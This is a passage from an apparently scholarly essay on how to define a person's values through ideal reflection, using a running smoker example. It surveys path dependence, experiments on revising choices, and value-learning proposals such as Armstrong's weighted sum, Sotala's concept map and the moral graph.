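If this argument works, Caligula contradicts himself when he treats his victims' suffering as a mere source of pleasure, since his own aims matter only if humanity does. The fourth step is the hardest to accept. Korsgaard compares reasons to the meanings of words, which people must be able to share. Caligula can agree that his victims understand his reasons but deny that this gives anyone else a reason to help him. He can also claim that his aims matter to him because they are his, not because humans in general have aims. Gibbard, who introduced Caligula in a discussion of Korsgaard's work, didn't think that consistency alone could rule such a person out.

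#### Realism

Realists about value can say that Caligula has made no error in reasoning and is still wrong, because suffering is bad whatever anyone wants. The view in *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?* is that something is desirable when it is fitting to desire it, whether or not an informed person would desire it. Caligula's desires are well informed but don't fit their objects. Realism matches what most people feel about him more closely than subjectivism or Street's constructivism does, and it doesn't need Smith's or Korsgaard's claim that he must be irrational.

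Realists have a harder time explaining how anyone finds out what is valuable. If Caligula can reflect perfectly and still be wrong about everything that matters, so can the rest of us. A realist may answer that Caligula started with corrupt desires and we started with better ones, but Caligula would say the reverse. If Byrnes is right that human drives and culture shape all of our deliberation, a realist needs a reason to think they pointed us towards the truth.

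Even a realist can use ideal reflection to define a person's values, as long as nobody takes the result to show what is valuable. Caligula's values, for example, are horrible but clearly his. A realist and Street could follow the same procedure to find out what the smoker values, and both might conclude that she would quit. Suppose instead that, after learning everything and thinking it over for years, she no longer cared what became of her children. Street would have to ask whether anything in her own standpoint still counted against this, while the realist could say immediately that her reflection had gone wrong.

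## Whether reflection leads to one answer

If the smoker's values are what she would endorse after ideal reflection, there has to be something she would endorse. Suppose that after thinking for ten years under perfect conditions, she would decide to quit. Suppose also that if she had spent those ten years considering the same facts in a different order, under equally good conditions, she would have decided that cigarettes were worth it. By this definition, she would both value quitting and not value it.

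This is worse than not knowing the answer. A definition can still work when nobody knows what she would conclude after ten years, but it fails if she could reach two conflicting conclusions and no one has added a rule for picking one. Ordinary indecision is less of a problem, because if she ended up torn between music and medicine however she reflected, that would itself be a definite result.

Whether different people need to reach the same answer depends on what the definition is for. If it only has to describe one smoker's values, her neighbour can reflect perfectly and still want to smoke. Agreement matters when we speak of "human values" as a single thing, and for proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition, which would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Smith's hope of showing that Caligula is irrational also depends on agreement, because his argument requires all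 fully rational people to share some desires.

### Why reflection might not settle

*[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* contrasts moral reflection with mathematics. Given enough time, an agent that likes certain axioms and whatever follows from them will end up liking the same statements regardless of the order in which it proves theorems, because the order doesn't affect what the axioms imply. Byrnes thinks human reflection is messier, because people also have feelings about ways of thinking. Someone may come to like the idea of trusting her gut, or of distrusting it, and that will change how she treats every later argument.

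For example, the smoker might read a book about self-deception and become suspicious of any argument that would let her go on smoking. If she had first read a memoir by a woman who regretted a lifetime of dieting, she might instead have become suspicious of arguments about health. Byrnes concludes that the result could depend on the path she takes (path dependence). She might also cycle between trusting her gut until she regrets the results and trusting cold calculation until it makes her miserable.

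A toy model with invented numbers shows how the order of arguments could matter. The smoker starts by giving her later health a weight of 0.5, where 0 means she cares only about enjoyment now and 1 means she cares only about later health. Each argument she hears recommends a weight. She accepts an argument only if that weight is within 0.3 of her current one, and then moves halfway towards it. Her doctor argues for 0.75, and a friend who thinks life is short argues for 0.25.

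If the doctor speaks first, his target is 0.25 away, so she accepts his argument and moves to 0.625. The friend's target is now 0.375 away, so she dismisses the friend's argument. If the friend speaks first, she accepts the friend's argument, moves to 0.375 and then dismisses the doctor's. If both keep repeating their arguments, she drifts towards 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so the gap between the two outcomes grows from 0.25 to nearly 0.5.

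Other rules for handling the same two arguments give other results:

| Her rule | Doctor, then friend | Friend, then doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss distant targets, otherwise move halfway | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Accept everything and move halfway each time | 0.4375 | 0.5625 |
| Average her starting weight and all the targets so far | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the second rule, whoever speaks last has the advantage. If the doctor and the friend keep taking turns, the smoker's weight ends up swinging between about 0.42 and 0.58 forever, which is a small version of Byrnes's cycle. Under the third rule, order makes no difference, so path dependence isn't inevitable. But anyone who makes the third rule part of ideal reflection has to justify that choice, since the rule counts a bad argument as heavily as a good one. And if the smoker can reconsider her rule along the way, as Byrnes thinks people do, one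 of the speakers may talk her out of using the third rule.

#### Different people, different ends

Even if each person's reflection reached a stable answer, their answers might differ. Byrnes thinks nearly all humans have the same innate drives but in different strengths. For example, he thinks people differ in how strongly they feel compassion, the need for admiration and the desire for revenge. These differences matter because many moral questions involve conflicting intuitions. Two magistrates may both pity a young thief and want him punished. If one feels slightly more pity and the other slightly more anger, they could agree on every fact and still disagree about the sentence.

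Byrnes guesses that people's conclusions would differ in important ways across the whole population, not just in unusual cases such as sociopaths. He expects life history, especially the ideas a person grows up among, to add to the differences. He has no measurements to support this, and we can't work out how far apart people would end up just from knowing that their drives vary.

Byrnes has related doubts about reflection by whole societies, though he says his confidence in them is low. He suspects that many detailed versions of coherent extrapolated volition would be equally plausible in advance but give importantly different results. Some people hope instead for a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what it values before doing anything irreversible. He worries that its conclusions would depend on its rules of government and debate, with no obvious way to tell which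 rules were correct.

He also wonders whether changes in values over the generations are closer to a random walk than to progress. They would look like progress either way, because each generation judges the past by the values it has ended up with. This creates a tension for people who want their descendants to be free to grow morally but also want a future full of friendship and play, with very little suffering. Descendants who are free to change their values might stop caring about friendship.

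### Who chooses the procedure?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had taken something like the ideal-reflection view as his best guess about what makes things valuable. He began to doubt it when he asked which procedure counts as ideal. He considers three ways to choose the procedure: without consulting the person's attitudes, by her actual attitudes, or by the attitudes she would have if idealised.

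The most natural way to define a person's ideal reflection without consulting her attitudes is to require full information. Carlsmith thinks this leaves too much open, because if the facts she knows now can't settle what to want for its own sake, the remaining facts won't either. Facts can also change people in ways that are hard to classify. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her would call the change brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. Someone has to decide whether her ideal reflection includes reading the novel, and that decision may determine whether she counts as valuing other people's welfare.

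A test that excluded any influence that would have worked whatever its content would rule out an orator who could persuade her of anything. It would probably also exclude people's attachments to their home town and family, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. And it would still allow the novel's influence, because that depends on the novel's content.

The smoker's actual attitudes may not settle how she should reflect. She may be as divided about that as she is about cigarettes, trusting calm analysis on some days and her feelings on others. Even if she has a settled opinion, letting it decide would protect it from correction. Some people would choose a method that fixed their present beliefs early and shut out further evidence, and others would want to tell them they were making a mistake.

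Carlsmith points out that it is circular to reply that these people would choose better if they were more idealised, much like holding a vote on the best voting system and insisting on using the best voting system for that vote. Requiring a procedure that the person would approve of after going through it helps little, because a skilled brainwasher could easily leave his victims grateful for their new beliefs.

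There is also no obvious place to stop checking. If ten copies of the smoker thought about her values for a thousand years, she could ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or why nobody had checked their reasoning. Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires raised the same problem, but he could appeal to the smoker's satisfaction with her own mind. Satisfaction is less useful here, because several incompatible reflections might each leave her satisfied.

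### The case for convergence

Different procedures might still lead to similar conclusions. Byrnes accepts that almost all humans have the same kinds of drives. If so, most people start their reflection with some concern for their children, some dislike of pain and some wish for company. It would be surprising if many of them ended up indifferent to all three.

Reflection also corrects factual errors, and many disagreements about what to do are partly disagreements about facts. Suppose one smoker thinks 20% of people who smoke as she does will get lung cancer, another thinks 80% will, and each holds her opinion as firmly as if she had seen ten cases. They then learn that 150 of 1,000 similar smokers got the disease. If each adds this evidence to her ten cases, the first arrives at (2 + 150)/1,010, or 15.0%, and the second at (8 + 150)/1,010, or 15.6%. The gap between them shrinks from 60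 percentage points to less than one, and the order in which they heard about the 1,000 people would make no difference.

The smokers' views on how much later health matters won't necessarily converge in the same way. The records show how many people got cancer, but not how much a healthy old age matters compared with a pleasant afternoon. Information reduces disagreement to the extent that people disagree about something it measures. It is hard to know in advance how much disagreement about values is of that kind. De Font-Reaulx's misinformed smoker would probably change her mind, but the neighbour who knows the risks and loves smoking might not.

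A more modest hope is that different reflections will partly agree. Carlsmith doubts that many idealised versions of himself would devote their lives to eating bricks, and if none would, he can safely call doing so a mistake for him. One could define the smoker's values as whatever all her acceptable reflections have in common. But the more reflections we accept, the less they will have in common, and we need a reason for excluding any. Bernheim and Rangel's method for ranking options has the same weakness.

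Some defenders of coherent extrapolated volition accept that slightly different versions of the process could lead to different futures. They would be content with one drawn at random because they expect almost any of them to be good. That could be a sensible reason to run the process, but it doesn't justify calling the result what people really valued all along, since a different draw would have had an equal claim to that description.

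### What people do when they reconsider

The best-known case of someone changing his choices on reflection is Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to make choices like these, in which each row shows what a lottery pays depending on which of 100 tickets comes up:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
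|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, risky | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people take the safe option first and the risky option second. This breaks Savage's "sure-thing principle", by which people should ignore any outcome that is the same whichever option they take. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize under both options, and without those tickets the two choices are identical. Savage broke the principle too, but later changed his answers and said that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original pattern was reasonable.

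In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 participants choices of this kind, showed them arguments against what they had chosen, and asked them to choose again. The most common pattern was still to break the principle. The sample was too small for much statistical analysis, and the choices were hypothetical.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of later experiments on whether people break such rules by mistake or on purpose. In one of them, Humphrey and Kruse repeated Slovic and Tversky's test with 147 people and real payments. At first, 60 participants broke the principle and 87 obeyed it. The 60 then read an argument for the principle, and 32 began obeying it. The 87 read Allais's argument against it, and 33 stopped obeying it. The number who broke it was almost unchanged, at 61, but 50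 of these now did so in the way Allais had defended.

Reflection changed many individual choices here without bringing the group closer to agreement. In separate work, Kruse found that participants who saw both arguments were about as likely to switch as those who saw only one, which suggests that people don't simply follow whichever argument they read. Some participants may not have understood the argument they rejected.

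#### Keeping the rule or the choice

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) started with general rules rather than particular lotteries. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six standard rules of rational choice, such as transitivity (if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C). Participants could let a rule determine a choice or choose for themselves, and this decision could affect their earnings. About 85% chose to follow each rule. Only about 10% chose to follow its opposite, which the researchers included to check that people weren't simply accepting every rule.

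Participants then chose between lotteries that tempted them to break the rules. Those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had adopted, and let them change either or neither. Of 468 conflicts, participants resolved 47% by changing their lottery choices and 13% by giving up the rule. They left 37% as they were and made some other change in the remaining 3%.

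Beck's account of purified preferences left open whether the smoker should give up her concern for health or her cigarettes. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that when people do resolve a conflict between a general rule and a particular choice, they usually keep the rule and change the choice. If the smoker treats "protect my health" as such a rule, her own way of resolving conflicts would favour quitting. But keeping a rule about lotteries takes little sacrifice, whereas keeping hers would mean forgoing a cigarette every day.

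The average also combines rules with very different results. Participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 66% of conflicts over transitivity. For independence, a rule closely related to Savage's principle, they did so in only 34% of conflicts and left 47% unresolved. Some participants may have been tired, since people tended to leave more conflicts unresolved towards the end, though in the main experiment this increase could have been due to chance.

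A follow-up with 500 people online tested only independence. Participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31%. So some of these revisions may reflect a willingness to follow any rule once one has adopted it. People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection, which rewards resisting a tempting wrong answer, were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule. People who scored above average did each about equally often. If careful thought led everyone to accept independence, we would expect the higher scorers to favor keeping the rule more than the lower scorers did.

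Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked nearly 600 Cornell students how they would invest for retirement in hypothetical situations, showed them where their answers conflicted with basic principles, and let them reconsider. The revised answers were, on average, more consistent with almost all of the principles. But people can become more consistent without moving closer to agreement, because a cautious investor and a bold one can each remove every contradiction from their choices and still differ as much as before.

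#### Order effects in philosophers

None of these experiments varied the order of the arguments to see whether people would reach different conclusions. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman came close to this when they had more than 300 professional philosophers, who have more practice at moral reflection than almost anyone, judge familiar pairs of cases in different orders. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone can save them in the first case by pushing a man in front of the trolley, and in the second by turning it onto a track where it will kill one person. People who consider the push first are more likely to judge the two actions alike.

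The philosophers' judgements depended on order about as much as other people's. Order also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards, such as the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. Byrnes describes this sort of influence, since a person who has accepted a principle may use it to judge the next case. In a later study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. The order effects were no smaller, even among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue.

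These results make it hard to claim that training and a little more thought remove path dependence, but they show much less about ten years of reflection. A philosopher who learned that the order of two cases had influenced her could reconsider them in the other order, discuss them with colleagues and return to them a month later. Over time, such small influences might cancel out, as they do under the averaging rule in the toy model, or grow, as they do when the smoker stops listening to distant arguments. An experiment that ends within an hour can't show which happens, and nobody has repeated ten years of one person's reflection to see whether the result changes.

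### Having to choose

Carlsmith's remaining worry is that the ideal-reflection view encourages people to be passive about their values. Suppose the smoker has all the information she could want and asks what she should do. On this view, she should do whatever she would do with full information. But she already has full information, and she would try to do what she should. She could repeat this loop forever, because each version of her leaves the decision to another.

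Carlsmith suggests that at some point a person has to choose, and that this choice partly creates her values instead of discovering them. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be someone like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. On this view, idealised selves are advisers whom a person may trust to different degrees. The smoker might listen closely to a version of herself who had talked to a hundred former smokers, and much less to one so altered that she could no longer follow its reasons.

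A choice seems arbitrary if no further standard determines whether it is right. Carlsmith admits that he has no complete reply to this objection, though he thinks such choices differ from picking between two identical tins of soup, where the chooser doesn't care which she gets. His view also weakens the claim that reflection reveals what a person valued all along. If the smoker's choice helps to create her values, then before she chose, there may have been no complete answer about what she valued for an observer to find.

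Lukas Gloor rejects the argument that deferring to ideal reflection is a safe bet for people who already have firm convictions. According to that argument, if all good reflections converge, the smoker loses by trusting her present opinions, and if they don't, no answer is better than another, so she loses nothing by deferring. But a mother who is certain that her children matter has something to lose if open-ended reflection might change her mind, whether or not other ways of reflecting would lead to the same conclusion. Someone who is undecided has less to lose. The smoker could therefore reflect freely about cigarettes while refusing to reconsider whether her children matter.

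## Procedures that turn preferences into values

The smoker can leave some questions about her values open for years, but someone building an assistant to act on those values needs a procedure that produces an answer. A few researchers have proposed such procedures, and each must account for a person who wants cigarettes and wants not to want them.

### Armstrong's weighted sum

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from her mistakes. Armstrong then tried supplying the missing assumptions by hand. His essay *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* aims for an adequate answer rather than an elegant one. An adequate answer avoids disaster by the person's current values and gives strong influence to any value she holds strongly, unless her other values firmly oppose it. He thinks elegant theories, such as the view that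 only pleasure matters, usually leave out much of what people care about.

Armstrong's research agenda of June 2019 starts with what he calls partial preferences. These are comparisons a person makes inside a mental model, between situations that differ in a few respects while everything else stays in the background. The smoker has one when she pictures herself out of breath on the school stairs and winces, and another when she pictures the first puff after lunch. These preferences don't rank complete futures, because each picture covers only part of her life.

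The earlier essay explains how to combine such fragments. Each thing she might care about, such as relief or health, has a function R that scores possible futures. Each statement v that she might agree with has a weight w(v), for how strongly she holds it, and an endorsement e(v, R), for how far it approves or disapproves of R. The combined utility function is

U = Σ R × max[0, Σ w(v) e(v, R)]

where the inner sum runs over her statements and the outer one over the things she might care about. The max stops a weight from falling below zero. "I'm not worried about my lungs" can cancel her concern for health, but it shouldn't turn illness into a goal.

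Statements can also endorse or reject each other, which is how the method represents preferences about preferences. Armstrong avoids circularity by ordering the statements and adjusting each one's weight using only the statements before it. He then averages the results over every possible order.

Suppose the smoker holds these three statements, with invented weights:

- "I enjoy a cigarette after lunch" (0.6), which endorses relief.
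- "I want to stay healthy" (0.5), which endorses health.
- "I don't want to want cigarettes" (0.4), which fully rejects the first statement.

If the third statement comes before the first, it reduces the first one's weight to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it comes after, the weight stays at 0.6. Each happens in half of the orders, so the first statement's average weight is 0.4. Let smoking ten cigarettes a day score 1 for relief and 0 for health, and let quitting score 0 for relief and 1 for health. Quitting then scores 0.5 overall and smoking 0.4.

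The result also depends on how the analyst puts relief and health on a common scale, a problem that the essay sets aside. One simple rule gives the worst available option 0 and the best 1. Suppose the analyst adds the option of smoking forty a day, which would do her health twice as much harm as ten a day and bring no extra relief. Forty a day now scores 0 for health, ten a day 0.5 and quitting 1, so ten a day gets 0.4 for relief plus 0.5 × 0.5 for health:

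| Rule | Ten a day | Quitting | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the preference about preferences | 0.6 | 0.5 | Smoke |
| Average over all orders | 0.4 | 0.5 | Quit |
| The same, with forty a day on the scale | 0.65 | 0.5 | Smoke |

Nobody suggested that she smoke forty cigarettes a day, and nothing about her has changed. Armstrong would let her own opinions about the rules influence which rule applies, but he doubts that many people have such opinions. He suspects that people who have them mostly want a particular value to win.

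#### Forecasting her reflection

People haven't thought about everything, so Armstrong also uses forecasts of what they would come to think. In his example, someone who first hears about liposuction in a sentence beginning "lazy people can cheat by" may oppose it, while someone who hears "efficient people can optimise by" may approve. He proposes averaging over futures in which the person considers the matter and develops her views "naturally", without undue influence from the AI. Defining these futures means deciding which kinds of reflection count, and Armstrong calls the exact definition vitally important but says he doesn't yet have one.

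The forecasts can also count against a person's current wish. Armstrong describes someone who sees himself as disciplined and wants to be slim, but who will predictably give up when dieting becomes painful and learn to accept his weaknesses. Under most reasonable futures, his wish to be slim gets a low weight. Similarly, if the one of the two brothers who kept failing to quit smoking would eventually accept being a smoker, the method discounts his current wish to quit. His values then depend on how severely his body reacts to withdrawal. One could exclude futures shaped by withdrawal as unnatural, but that would be another normative assumption.

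Some people will also reject the answer because a machine produced it. For example, a smoker who learns that an AI has worked out she wants to quit may smoke in protest. Armstrong isn't sure how to resolve this, or how much it matters.

### Concepts that carry feelings

Armstrong's method requires a measure of how strongly a person holds each value. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, suggests looking at the feelings attached to the person's concepts. On his account, a brain groups situations that have led to reward, and the resulting concept acquires a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, which psychologists call affect. He proposes that these concepts are a person's values, and that their affect at least partly encodes the brain's forecast of future reward. A concept is an intrinsic value if it stays attractive after the original source of reward has gone, and an instrumental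 one if it doesn't.

Concepts can guide people in new situations, which is one advantage they have over a bare ranking of options. American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A ranking that puts unlimited ownership above limited ownership doesn't show that this change might be acceptable. But someone who knows why people wanted to own land can see that a plane passing high overhead hardly affects them.

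Sotala outlines how a machine could learn a person's values:

1. Find out what produces reward for her, including food, pain, emotions and moral intuitions.
2. Map her concepts and the affect attached to each.
3. Use the map to rank outcomes, much as her own brain would.
4. If an outcome is unfamiliar, predict how much reward she would get from living in it, and so how she would come to value it.
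5. If her values conflict, predict which side would feel right to her after she had thought about both.

The smoker's wish to quit would appear on this map as unpleasant affect around "being a smoker" or pleasant affect around "quitting". Sotala admits that his framework doesn't fully explain why people act against such wishes. As a preliminary conjecture, he counts "liking" and mostly leaves out "wanting", because wanting something without enjoying it seems closer to a compulsion. The map would then include cigarettes for a smoker only if she still enjoys them.

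The fourth step is risky because a life on heroin might produce a lot of reward and make her value the drug. As a safeguard, Sotala requires the machine to judge its own actions by her existing values, so it couldn't rewrite her brain against her wishes. But it could still overrate a drugged life when ranking unfamiliar outcomes.

Sotala expects the result to depend on the order in which a person considers her dilemmas. He suggests that, if there is no single correct end point, the machine might use this to nudge her towards the values that are easiest to satisfy, provided that her current values allow it. For a heavily addicted smoker, these might be values that let her be content with smoking.

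### Values as ways of paying attention

Joe Edelman, of the Meaning Alignment Institute, defines values by what people attend to when they choose. The fullest statement is in Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* It starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria people use in choosing which aren't merely instrumental, and makes the idea more precise in three steps:

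- An attentional policy is a criterion that a person pays attention to when making a choice.
- The policy is constitutive if she considers attending to it part of living well, and not just a means to something else.
- A value is a set of constitutive policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion shows what she values. The definition also distinguishes values that share a name. For example, one person who values honesty may attend to doubts about her own claims, and another to moments when her words don't match what she feels.

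The definition depends mostly on its second step, which is a kind of endorsement. After lunch, the smoker's attention keeps returning to the packet, so attention alone would make her craving a value. The second step excludes the craving only if she judges that attending to cigarettes is not part of living well.

However, the procedure can reveal something worth keeping in the habit, which simply asking a smoker whether she endorses smoking cannot. If asked what she looks for in a smoking break, she might mention unhurried talk with colleagues. That could be one of her values, and nicotine patches don't provide it. A smoker who is conflicted at every level, and so fails Frankfurt's test of identification, could have both this value and a concern for her health.

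The definition depends on choices, so it suits people who have had choices to make. By this definition, Strawson's Weather Watchers, who care about the weather but can't do anything about it, would have no values.

### The moral graph

In the first large trial of this idea, Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, to help decide how ChatGPT should answer difficult questions. Each participant picked one of three cases: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

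A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider. If she replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good the rule protected, when she had lived by it, or what someone she admired would attend to. It checked that her criteria weren't just means to some other goal and summarised them on a "values card", which she could correct. A program merged cards that seemed to express the same value.

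Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because it clarifies what mattered about the other or balances it against further concerns. GPT-4 wrote short stories about characters who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the character had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow, or edge, from the first value to the second. The resulting network is the moral graph.

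They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, which gives more credit for an arrow from a highly ranked value. Suppose one person judges that "staying fit" is wiser than "resisting temptation", and another that "having energy for my family" is wiser than "staying fit". The last two values have one vote each. In the usual version of PageRank, each of three values starts with 0.05 and passes on 85% of its score:

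- Resisting temptation: 0.05
- Staying fit: 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0925
- Having energy for my family: 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.0925 ≈ 0.129

The family value wins even though nobody compared it with resisting temptation. This result assumes that judgements of wisdom carry over from one pair of values to the next, which Klingefjord and colleagues say needs more research.

#### Results

The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a card. The graph had 85 distinct values, 100 edges and only one small cycle, in which following the arrows leads back to the start. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. The process did better on every relevant survey question than two comparison studies, in which 300 people each voted on one another's written statements.

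Klingefjord and colleagues looked for signs that relevant experience mattered. They found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of them. It rose in the PageRank ranking as more people's judgements were added, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This is encouraging, though it concerns only one value on one question.

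Participants also chose values from other scenarios about as often as values from their own (38.3% against 38.2%), which suggests that the cards weren't tied to the scenarios that produced them.

#### What approval of the process can show

One published interview shows how much a participant's answer can change during the procedure. The participant began by saying that life is sacred to God and that abortion would be murder. Her final card, "Religious Adherence", says ChatGPT should help users act on their religious beliefs, and it doesn't mention the sacredness of life. When she objected that she couldn't encourage Muslims or Buddhists to follow their faiths, the chatbot replied that her card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, although the researchers were collecting cards to build a shared guide for a model's behaviour. She accepted the card "only with fellow Christians".

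The researchers think the interview succeeded in getting beneath ideology to personal values. It may have, or it may have replaced a belief about abortion with a milder one about religion. Choice-blindness experiments give reason for caution, since they show that many people will defend an opinion they have just been led to think is theirs.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that asking people about their preferences helps to form those preferences. They cite evidence that making a choice changes later preferences most when the original ones were weak or uncertain. Participants in the moral graph study said the process gave them a clearer idea of what mattered to them, but they would probably say this whether the interview had uncovered their values or helped to create them.

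The stories raise a similar problem, because the researchers told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that they need to do more work on how far a convincing story can sway people. In a stronger test, they would also write an equally convincing story for the opposite change and see whether participants approved of that too.

The 89% figure is also hard to interpret. According to an appendix, it is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. But according to the main text, the researchers asked these people whether their value's position was fair, and someone can think the position is fair while still preferring their own value. The researchers excluded the roughly 4% of conflicts they could not resolve. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the study can't show whether people would like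 the resulting model's behaviour. The agreement it found among Americans may not extend to countries with very different cultures.

### Thick models of value

All three researchers behind the moral graph later helped to lead a broader proposal with many co-authors. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, treat attentional policies as one example of a "thick" model of value, meaning one that restricts what can count as a value without choosing people's values for them. They compare this to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they talk about. They describe four kinds of restriction:

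- **Topic or format.** A model can exclude criteria that are only means to something else, such as acquiring wealth.
- **Practice.** It can require that people use the value to justify what they do, or arrived at it by grappling with real moral situations.
- **Fitness.** It can favour considerations that remain useful from many points of view, as honesty tends to.
- **Improvement.** It can require a value to correct or reconcile earlier ones. Respect for the listener, for example, may explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

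Edelman and colleagues offer this as an alternative to two common approaches. Preference models record that someone puts her career before her relationships, but not whether she does so from ambition or social pressure. Written principles such as "be helpful" are too vague. If a student asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam, it could help by supplying them, by refusing so that the student learns, or by explaining the ideas.

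They also have a good argument that collecting more preferences doesn't avoid the need for theory. A researcher could ask a person to make infinitely many comparisons, so someone has to choose a few. To learn whether she values integrity, the researcher might ask about telling the truth when it is unkind, or keeping a promise under pressure. Only someone who already has an idea of integrity would know to ask these questions.

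But the restrictions aren't as neutral as a grammar. Edelman and colleagues want to separate things that "most people would recognize as legitimate values" from tastes, fads and addictions. The experiments on the true self found that observers tend to regard what they approve of as deep. A majority might therefore call the neighbour's love of smoking an addiction, however carefully he had thought about it, and call an equally stubborn love of mountaineering a value. The improvement test has a related problem, because people who reflect in different orders may each see their own path as progress. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

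### Fitting weights to named values

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the question of what counts as a value by starting with a list of names. Their method then learns two things. From comparisons between pairs of behaviours, it learns what each name means in a particular setting, which they call the value's grounding. From a person's behaviour, it learns how much weight she gives to each value. If Rᵢ scores an action a in state s by value i, her total is

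R(s, a) = Σ wᵢ Rᵢ(s, a)

and the weights wᵢ are her "value system".

They evaluate the method in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of route choice on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The hard part of the firefighting simulation is learning what the values mean. In the route-choice simulation, it is learning the weights, because the values are correlated.

For the smoker, the list might contain health, relief and company. People would compare pairs of her days on each value, and the program would then look for weights that explain what she does. Suppose only health and relief matter, their weights add up to 1, and smoking scores 1 for relief and 0 for health, while abstaining scores the reverse. An agent that follows its weights will smoke only if relief has at least half the weight. A smoker who lights up after most lunches will therefore appear to value relief more than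 health, as she would under revealed preference theory.

Correlation makes this problem worse. If she smokes only with colleagues, relief and company always arrive together. A weight of 0.5 on relief and 0.1 on company then predicts the same choices as the reverse, although the first means she smokes mainly for the nicotine and the second means she smokes mainly for the company.

The method gives her weights that she can read and dispute, unlike a single unexplained reward function. She might say that they describe her habits, not her values. But Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues designed the method for agents whose values primarily guide their behaviour, and it has no step for taking her objection into account. Thick models can include her reasons, but there are still few ways to calculate anything from them.

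### Norms for a role

Tan Zhi-Xuan, a lead author of *Full-Stack Alignment*, had earlier written *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* with other colleagues. It argues that an AI system serving one person in a particular role should aim to meet the standards appropriate to that role, rather than aim at her preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Preferences still matter as evidence. When people compare two answers and pick the less harmful one, their choice helps a machine learn what harmlessness requires, but it doesn't reveal a "true reward function" in anyone's head.

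This makes the smoker's case much easier for a designer, because an assistant no longer has to determine whether the craving or the wish to quit is really hers. A good shopping assistant might sell her cigarettes when she asks, not order more unprompted, and help her find patches if she says she wants to quit. A good medical assistant would bring up quitting without being asked.

The drawback is that the procedure no longer identifies what she values. Whoever defines the role decides instead, and she may disagree with them about how much a good assistant should interfere. The accepted standards of a role are also not always good. Huckleberry Finn's town expected a decent boy to turn in an escaped slave, and Huck did better by helping Jim instead.

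One answer, which Edelman and colleagues take from social contract theory, is to accept only norms that the people affected could justify to each other. Jim had no reason to accept a rule that returned him to slavery, which gives us a principled objection to the town's standard. But this requirement again raises the question of which people to consult and what sort of reflection to expect of them.

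The six approaches answer that question in different ways:

| Procedure | Input | Whose judgement filters it | Reflection it allows | Main normative assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's weighted sum | Partial preferences, with weights and endorsements | The person's preferences about preferences, combined by the designer's rules | Forecasts of how her views would develop "naturally" | How to scale and combine values; which futures are natural |
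| Sotala's concept map | Sources of reward, and the affect attached to concepts | Her present feelings and values | Considering a conflict until one side feels right | "Liking" reveals values better than "wanting" |
| Moral graph | Interviews about what people attend to | Each participant for her own card; other participants for what is wiser | The interview, and stories about changing values | Values aren't merely instrumental; judgements of wisdom carry over between pairs |
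| Thick models | Structured descriptions of values, norms and reasons | The theory of value built into the model | Changes that correct or reconcile earlier values | What can count as a value, and as an improvement |
| Value-system learning | A list of values, comparisons and behaviour | Whoever writes the list and makes the comparisons | None built in | Behaviour follows values, and values add up |
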